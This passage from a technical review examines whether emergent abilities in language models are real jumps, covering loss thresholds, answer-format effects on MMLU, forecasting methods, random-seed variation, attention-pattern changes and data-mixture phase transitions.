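This definition can account for the size thresholds that Wei and colleagues reported. For models trained on a fixed amount of text, loss follows the scaling law *L* = *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α. Here *N* is the number of parameters, *L*∞ is the loss that would remain however large the model became, and *N*₀ and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. The threshold size follows in three steps:

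1. The ability appears when *L*∞ + (*N*₀/*N*)^α falls to η, so that (*N*₀/*N*)^α = η − *L*∞.
2. Raising both sides to the power 1/α gives *N*₀/*N* = (η − *L*∞)^(1/α).
3. Solving for *N* gives *N* = *N*₀(η − *L*∞)^(−1/α).

For example, with the invented values η = 2.2, *L*∞ = 1.7 and α = 0.25, the threshold size is *N*₀ × 0.5^(−4), or 16*N*₀. If η were 2.1 instead, the threshold size would be about 39*N*₀, so a small error in the loss threshold produces a large error in the predicted size. If *L*∞ were above η, no model would be large enough without more or better training data.

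Below the threshold, scores rise gradually as loss falls. Since loss changes smoothly with size, the curve bends at the threshold rather than jumping. The results therefore bear more on predictability than on discontinuity. Someone who had tested only models with a loss above 2.2 would have seen a flat line and had no reason to expect the later rise. The results don't settle whether anything else changes inside the model at that point. Berti and colleagues point out that the evidence is correlational, and suspect that lower loss and the new abilities have a common cause.

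### What the MMLU threshold may mark

*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) shows two common ways to give a model an MMLU question. In the letter format, the prompt lists the options as A to D and the model answers with a letter. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer. According to *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for testing language models, the letter format is unnatural for a model trained to predict the next token. A model might give "Madrid" a high probability as the capital of Spain and still be unable to connect Madrid with the letter B.

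The MMLU threshold could therefore be where models learn the format rather than where they acquire the knowledge. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) cites a case that fits this explanation. SmolLM2, a small open model, scored above 25% in the letter format only after training on 6 trillion tokens, while its score in the cloze format had levelled off much earlier. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) tracked a 1.6-billion-parameter model's scores in both formats on an Arabic version of the test during training, and concluded that the cloze format measured progress more reliably.

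Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found a similar effect on other tasks. They borrowed the idea of task demands from developmental psychology, where a child who has an ability may still fail a test of it because of the test's instructions. They tested 13 models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters on a more demanding and a less demanding version of each of four tasks. The gap between versions was generally larger for smaller models, and the interaction with size was statistically significant on three of the four tasks. One model they followed through training showed abilities earlier on the less demanding versions.

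Hu and Frank's grammar task is the closest to letter-format MMLU. In the demanding version, a model read two sentences and had to say which was more grammatical by answering 1 or 2. In the other version, Hu and Frank checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Models from two families scored barely above chance when they had to answer with a number, while comparing probabilities generally gave better results. Hu and Frank did not test MMLU, so their results make the format explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

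Continuous metrics do not solve this problem. If a model cannot connect letters with answers, its probabilities for the letters will be no better than chance either. Three other findings count against the format explanation:

- Du and colleagues describe the prompts for RACE, a reading test, as similar to those for MMLU, yet scores on RACE improved from the start. They think that MMLU has a threshold because it is harder. The comparison is a strong one only if models had to answer both tests with a letter.
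- Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that MMLU scores began to rise at the same loss whether the prompt had five worked examples or none. If models had simply not understood what kind of answer to give, examples should have helped. However, fine-tuning did move that point, even when it could change the weights only in a very restricted way. The models may therefore have been close to handling the format already.
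- GSM8K asks for a number rather than a choice of options, and its threshold was also around 2.2.

Du and colleagues scored GSM8K only by exact match, and each answer requires several steps, so the mirage argument could explain the flat part of its curve. They used continuous metrics only on the two examinations, where the format explanation applies, so none of the four datasets rules out both explanations.

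### Equal loss, different abilities

Du and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold of 2.2 has no fixed meaning outside their experiment. Some corpora are easier to predict than others, and loss per token also depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. If a model gives a word a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39 when the word is a single token, but averages 0.69 per token when the word is split in two. Snell and colleagues' OpenLLaMA models began to improve on MMLU at a loss of about 1.81, measured on the models' training data.

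Measuring every model on the same text removes one of these problems. On a shared collection of web pages, the first generation of OpenLLaMA began to improve on MMLU at a loss of 2.23 and the second at 2.32. Snell and colleagues take this as a sign that the second generation had better training data. It also had a different tokenizer, which could explain some of the gap. Measuring loss per character would avoid this problem. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 models in which a measure of this kind correlated at about −0.95 with scores on 12 benchmarks.

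Loss on the same text can still miss large differences in ability. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, took existing models and trained them further on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian. One version of each model saw only the new language, while the other saw a mixture with 20% English. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on the new language. In three of the six comparisons, the version without English had slightly lower perplexity and yet did worse on multiple-choice tests:

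| Model and new language | Perplexity with English | Perplexity without | Accuracy with English | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 2.82 | 2.79 | 42.5% | 35.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 1.52 | 1.48 | 49.4% | 46.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 3.25 | 3.05 | 30.8% | 26.9% |

The contrast was sharpest in the smaller Llama 2 model during its Basque training. Its accuracy rose by 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000 when the training data included English, but never rose sharply without it, although perplexity changed in almost the same way in both runs.

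Elhady and colleagues traced the difference to in-context learning. They wrote a test without natural language, in which a model had to infer a rule from examples, such as picking the largest number in each list. When the model was trained without English, its score fell almost to zero within the first few steps and recovered only partly. Its probabilities for the answers to the Basque tests worsened at the same time, long before the gap in accuracy became obvious at around step 3,000. Including English in only the first tenth of training prevented most of the damage.

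These results do not contradict Du and colleagues' main finding, which concerns models trained from scratch on one corpus. Elhady and colleagues trained their two versions on different data, and the versions' loss on English text might have differed even though their loss on Basque did not. But the results do show that loss on one kind of text is not a general measure of ability. A developer who changes the data partway through training cannot assume that the old threshold still applies.

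### Forecasting the threshold

Developers can forecast loss well. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes a method that predicts loss for models trained with up to about 20 times more computation. But developers can use a loss forecast to predict when an ability will appear only if they already know its threshold, and Du and colleagues found their thresholds by training models past them.

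Snell and colleagues tried to predict thresholds using only models that had not reached them. When a model is fine-tuned on a task, its scores start to rise at a higher pre-training loss, and the more fine-tuning data is used, the higher that loss is. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data, fitted a curve to the losses at which scores began to rise, and extended the curve down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. On four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 of the threshold later observed in larger models.

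The forecasts reached only a short way ahead. They succeeded with about 4 times less computation than the first successful models used on MMLU and GSM8K, and about 2 times less on tests of common sense and grammar. By comparison, GPT-3's addition scores jumped between its two largest versions, which differed by a factor of 13 in parameters alone. The method was also fragile. When Snell and colleagues left out the last checkpoint, the error for the common-sense test rose from 0.003 to almost 1. They contrast their results with OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4, which used 1,000 times less computation but covered tasks on which smaller models already had some success.

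Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, measured low success rates in models that appear to fail completely. Their method, PassUntil, samples answers to a question until one or two are correct, up to a limit of about 100,000 attempts. Dividing the number of correct answers by the number of attempts estimates the success rate, which can be as low as 1 in 100,000. They then fit the formula exp(−*cN*^(−α)) to these rates, where *c* and α are constants. The formula follows from the same reasoning as the mirage argument's *p*^*L*.

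The researchers used PassUntil on models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to predict that a model with 2.4 billion would solve 5.987% of a set of programming problems. It solved 5.990%, their most accurate prediction. On a task of guessing films from emoji, they predicted 0.31% and the true figure was 0.26%. The 2.4-billion-parameter model was only 1.6 times as large as the largest one they had used to make the predictions. PassUntil does not work for multiple-choice tests, because random guesses are right too often, so it cannot test the MMLU threshold. But it shows that a score of zero on a test such as GSM8K may hide a small and growing success rate.

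On five of eight BIG-bench tasks with deliberately unusual patterns, success rose faster than the formula allows, which Hu and colleagues call accelerated emergence. They prove that requiring several reasoning steps would have the opposite effect, because the hardest step would increasingly limit progress. They suggest instead that a model contains several mechanisms for a task, and that one that is weak in small models takes over in larger ones. If so, a forecast based on small models would follow the wrong mechanism. Their evidence is that a formula with two mechanisms fits the data better, but that formula also has more adjustable constants.

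Later work evaluates small models with a measure closer to how they were trained. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) computed a 1-billion-parameter model's loss on solutions written by a much stronger model, giving more weight to tokens the stronger model was more confident about. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the small model's accuracy was noisy and tended to fall during training, while its loss on written solutions improved steadily. Across six benchmarks, the small model's weighted loss tracked the accuracy of 13-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, with an average error of about 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points.

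To fit that relationship, Koh and colleagues needed accuracy results from the larger models. They then reused the relationship for a small model with 1 billion parameters and a large one with 7 billion, both trained on a different dataset. This method can save a developer from training a large model on every candidate dataset, but it does not predict when an ability that no model has yet shown will appear.

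## Whether jumps survive continuous measures: random seeds, attention patterns and data mixtures

Most scaling curves plot one training run per model size, so they can't show how much of a jump is due to chance, whatever the metric. Zhao and colleagues measured this by training small models hundreds of times at each size. They changed only the random seed, which determines random choices such as a run's starting weights and the order of its data. They found that a single run can succeed or fail outright even though the chance of success changes gradually with size.

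### The same model trained hundreds of times

In the first experiment, 200 models of each size learned to add numbers with up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. In the second, 250 models of each size learned to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 30 and were tested on sequences of 60. At many sizes the results were bimodal, with some models handling the longer problems well, others mostly failing, and few in between.

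Zhao and colleagues then drew a scaling curve for each seed. Some curves had high breakthroughness and others were close to straight lines. Models of different sizes do not start with related weights even when they share a seed, so each curve is a series of independent draws from the two clusters.

The following table uses invented numbers to show how this can produce a jump. In this example, failed runs score 5% and successful runs score 90% at every size.

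| Model size | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 30% | 30.5% | 5% |
| Second | 45% | 43.3% | 5% |
| Third | 55% | 51.8% | 90% |
| Largest | 70% | 64.5% | 90% |

The mean rises steadily, but the most common result jumps from 5% to 90% when the success rate passes one half. A researcher who trained one model of each size would have a 39% chance of seeing a single clean jump, and its position would depend on luck. About half the time, the score would fall at least once as the models grew.

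The addition results followed this pattern. The most common accuracy jumped at a certain size, while the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually, as did those runs' average score. The exception was the step from two layers to three, where the first successful runs appeared and were already fully successful. There was no intermediate stage at which all runs were slightly better. Zhao and colleagues take this step as marking the minimum capacity for the task, which is below the size at which most runs succeed. However, layers can only be added whole, so the experiment could not show whether the change would look gradual on a finer scale.

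In the counting experiment, mean accuracy first fell and then rose as the models got wider. The average score of the successful runs kept improving, and only the success rate dipped. A falling scaling curve may therefore also reflect a change in how often runs succeed.

### Clusters under continuous metrics

Exact match requires every digit of a 40-digit sum to be right, so the scoring could have produced the two clusters. To check, Zhao and colleagues rescored each answer by the loss on its worst token and averaged this over all answers. The clusters remained on addition. On counting, the failed runs spread into a wide bump but were still visible. The researchers chose the worst token because errors were rare and an average over all tokens would have hidden them. The choice of continuous metric can therefore affect whether a split appears.

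Pre-training large models hundreds of times would be too expensive, so for MMLU Zhao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They replaced the final attention layer and the output layer with random weights, then trained the whole model further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. With the 500-million-parameter model, they did this 80 times for each mixture:

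- When 5% of the data was MMLU questions, most runs scored close to 0%.
- At 10%, one cluster stayed near 0% and the other scored 25% or more.
- Above 20%, every run scored around the level of guessing or better.

At 10%, the split also appeared in the loss on the test questions. A dip test, which measures how far results depart from the closest distribution with a single peak, gave a p-value below 0.001. The split was not visible in the models' training loss, which formed one smooth peak across runs.

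Guessing would score 25%, so the failed models, which scored near 0%, were not giving valid answers. The runs split mainly by whether they relearned the answer format. This split is real under a continuous metric, but it supports the format explanation of the MMLU threshold rather than a sudden gain in knowledge.

The method also only approximates full pre-training. All the runs kept the lower layers of the same trained model, which could make them more alike than models trained from scratch. But the additional training was short, so a run with an unlucky start had little time to recover. With 10% MMLU data, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably scored at or above the level of guessing, but this may not be due to its size, because it had made five passes over the data and the smaller model only two.

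A third experiment avoided the stand-in by training small models from scratch on artificial English sentences. The models had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted both of two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb or moving the main one. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", only the second rule gives a correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Models with three layers mostly scored around 70% on such sentences. With six layers, most runs scored 100% and some scored 0%, because runs with different seeds had learned different rules. This split was also statistically significant under a continuous metric. But the runs at 0% had learned the other rule, so they are a poor model of an ability that has not appeared yet.

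### Jumps during training

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed models through training, whereas Zhao and colleagues compared finished models. They used Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. The tasks were simple, such as repeating a sequence, continuing a numbered list or working out which of two people received something. For each task, they tracked the probability that a model gave to the right next token of a single prompt.

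On the repetition task, the probability stayed very low and then shot up between one checkpoint and the next. Checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of the 143,000-step training run. The timing of the jump varied widely between seeds, but it came earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten versions learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters.

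Randomness in when the jump happens during training can explain why finished models form clusters. If training stops at step 143,000, a run that would have jumped at step 150,000 counts as a failure. Larger models jump earlier, so more of them do so before training stops, and the success rate rises with size.

To find out what had changed inside the models, Baherwani and colleagues compared the first successful checkpoint with the one before it:

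1. They gave the prompt to the later checkpoint and recorded each attention head's pattern, meaning how much weight it placed on each earlier token.
2. They gave the same prompt to the earlier checkpoint, replaced one head's pattern with the later version and measured the change in the right token's probability.
3. They picked the 16 heads with the largest effect and replaced their patterns together.

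The replacements recovered most of the gain, so the earlier checkpoint could already do most of the remaining computation and mainly lacked the right attention patterns. On the repetition task, one of the important heads had begun to attend to the previous token and another to the token the model needed to copy. The recovery is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the heads by their effect on the same prompt.

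A steady fall in loss over the whole of training cannot account for such a fast jump, although it can look like a late surge in probability, because probability is the exponential of minus the loss. If the probability rises from 2% to 80% between two checkpoints, the loss falls from 3.9 to 0.2, or by 3.7. A model that guesses evenly among about 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8, so the loss could have fallen at that rate for only about three intervals between checkpoints.

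The use of single prompts is a bigger limitation. Baherwani and colleagues chose single prompts because the jumps came at different times for different prompts on the same task. An average over many prompts, which is what a benchmark reports, would rise more gradually. The same model tended to use some of the same attention heads for different copying prompts. The sets of 16 heads overlapped by 23% on average, compared with about 5% by chance, so jumps at different times may share a mechanism.

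The timing may be less random for broader abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by van der Wal and colleagues in which capabilities generally appeared at similar stages of different runs, although some runs differed substantially.

### Tasks on which the loss itself drops

Baherwani and colleagues also trained models on artificial tasks for which they knew the correct attention pattern. In one task, a one-layer model was given 16 random bits and had to predict 16 more. Each new bit depended on whether the number of ones among three particular earlier bits was odd or even. The training loss stayed level for long periods and dropped sharply each time the model learned to predict another output bit. When the researchers biased the model's attention toward the correct bits, it learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

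The objection about probability does not apply to these drops, because they appear in loss, the continuous metric on which the mirage argument relies. But the task does not allow gradual progress. Someone who knows two of the three bits still has only an even chance of guessing the answer, so partial knowledge does not improve the score under any metric. Partial knowledge does help in most language tasks, since a model that knows only the topic of a text can already rule out many words.

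The other task had this feature to a lesser degree. The models predicted rows of coloured cells, where each cell depended on three neighbouring cells in the row before. With short rows the loss fell smoothly, and with longer rows it fell more abruptly after a plateau. With 512 cells per row, the models made no progress in 10,000 steps unless the researchers biased the models' attention. A model can therefore learn the same rule gradually or struggle to learn it at all, depending on how much text it must search.

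In both tasks, the jumps occur over training time rather than model size, like the earlier jump in in-context learning when induction heads formed. Baherwani and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial patterns, unlike those of induction heads, depend on fixed positions, and that their results may not extend to models above 410 million parameters or to more sophisticated abilities.

### Thresholds in model size and data mixture

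Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence on size in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented biographies of 320,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, and mixed them with ordinary web text. They trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 32 billion tokens of the mixture. The smaller models could recall almost none of the facts. Above a certain size, recall quickly rose to more than 60%, and that size was smaller when biographies made up more of the data.

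The share of biographies had its own threshold. These are the results for models with 70 million parameters, averaged over three seeds:

| Share of biographies in the data | Facts recalled |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 7.3% |
| 35% | 27.5% |
| 40% | 40.4% |
| 45% | 58.1% |

Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a share of 20%, recall stayed near zero even after training on each biography about 3,000 times. The transitions also appeared in validation loss, the loss on text held out from training, so exact-match scoring did not create them.

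Differences between random seeds do not explain them either. The three seeds gave similar results at every share, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points or less, so averaging over seeds would not remove the pattern. The runs did not split into successes and failures as those of Zhao and colleagues did, though three runs are too few to rule out occasional failures.

Gu and colleagues explain the thresholds by competition for a model's limited capacity. An ideal model would spend each unit of capacity where it reduces the total loss most. If *M* is the capacity, *r* the share of biographies and *p* the frequency of each fact within the biographies, the argument runs as follows:

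1. The loss on web text is *C* + *AM*^(−α), where *C*, *A* and α are constants. An extra unit of capacity reduces it by α*AM*^(−α−1), which shrinks as the model grows.
2. An extra unit spent on biographies reduces the loss on them by *p*, until the model has stored all the facts.
3. Storing facts therefore pays only when *rp* is greater than (1 − *r*)α*AM*^(−α−1).
4. The two sides are equal at a capacity of *M* = ((1 − *r*)α*A*/(*rp*))^(1/(α+1)), which is the threshold.

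Past the threshold, the model should use all additional capacity for facts until it has stored them all. Their formulas therefore imply that the loss on biographies stays flat and then falls in a straight line as capacity grows. The fall can look almost vertical on a scaling curve if the facts need much less capacity than the web text. Berti and colleagues take the results as evidence that sharp transitions do not require thresholded metrics. That is correct, although the loss in these formulas bends steeply without jumping.

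The jump is also partly predictable. In a related experiment with facts of different frequencies, Gu and colleagues predicted that doubling a model's size would lower the minimum frequency at which it could learn a fact by a factor of about 2.4. The measured factor was about 2.2. They used the same reasoning to improve recall by discarding data. A 410-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing when the biographies covered 1.28 million people. When it trained on a random quarter of those biographies, it recalled about 24% of the facts in the full set, because each remaining fact appeared more often.

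Real data is less uniform. Gu and colleagues note that Wikipedia contains both simple facts and difficult scientific theories, which may have different thresholds. A model might still learn each item suddenly, but its score on a test covering many items would rise more gradually.

### Gradual change across thousands of models

Sun and Wang (2025) studied existing models and reached the opposite conclusion. According to Berti and colleagues, they analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and 4,569 models on six harder ones. They fitted curves of performance against size, adjusting for architecture, and none of the twelve curves had a sharp transition. Performance changed gradually, often in waves, and gains became unpredictable above about 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. Sun and Wang call this pattern "gradual emergent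 abilities".

Pooling so many models could hide jumps in individual families. Suppose ten families each jump from 25% to 65%, but at ten different sizes. The average would rise by only four percentage points at each of those sizes. Differences in training data would spread the jumps out in this way. The statistical method also fits smooth curves, which tend to round off a sudden step.

The choice of metric does not explain the gradual curves either. Researchers usually score MMLU and several of the other benchmarks by accuracy, a thresholded metric that should make jumps within one model family look sharper. Sun and Wang's results are useful for estimating a model's score from its size alone, but they are little help in predicting whether a particular developer's next model will improve suddenly.

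Pooling questions of different difficulty can also make a scaling curve look more sudden than the curves for each difficulty level. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, sorted questions by difficulty. As models grew, performance on hard questions first fell and later rose, while performance on easy questions rose, fell and then improved steadily. These opposite trends initially cancelled out, so the average stayed flat before it rose, even though performance on both hard and easy questions was changing.

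### Many small jumps and a smooth loss curve

The quantization model of neural scaling, which Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023, offers an explanation of how a language model could learn skills suddenly without its overall loss falling in steps. It treats the language model's knowledge as a large number of separate skills, each learned abruptly. Barez and colleagues explain that these skills occur at different frequencies in the training data, so their combined effect on the loss can be smooth.

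Learning a single skill barely changes a model's average loss. If the skill matters for one token in 10,000 and reduces the loss on that token from 5 to 0.5, the average falls by only 0.00045. Many such drops can also add up to the regular curves that developers observe. Suppose the *k*-th most common skill contributes an amount proportional to 1/*k*² to the loss, and a model learns the most common skills first. After it has learned *n* of them, the remaining loss is roughly proportional to 1/*n*, which is a smooth power law.

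In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra looked for such hidden steps. Their method, POLCA, splits the change in each example's loss into parts that correspond to different directions of change in the model's parameters, then groups examples whose losses change in similar ways. In one group, the model had to predict "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence, and part of the loss on these examples changed suddenly during training.

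The ordinary loss on these groups was still smooth. The sudden changes appeared only along particular directions, and along some of them one group's loss rose while another's fell. The result shows that how a model learns can change abruptly even when its overall loss is smooth, but a change in one part of the loss is not necessarily a sudden gain in performance.

Conversely, an abrupt improvement in behaviour, even under a continuous metric, does not prove that any single component changed abruptly. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many attention heads gradually came to function as induction heads, and only their combined effect changed sharply. They also cite small models trained on modular arithmetic, in which the mechanism for solving new problems grew gradually while test scores stayed near chance. The scores rose suddenly once that mechanism had overtaken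 memorization.
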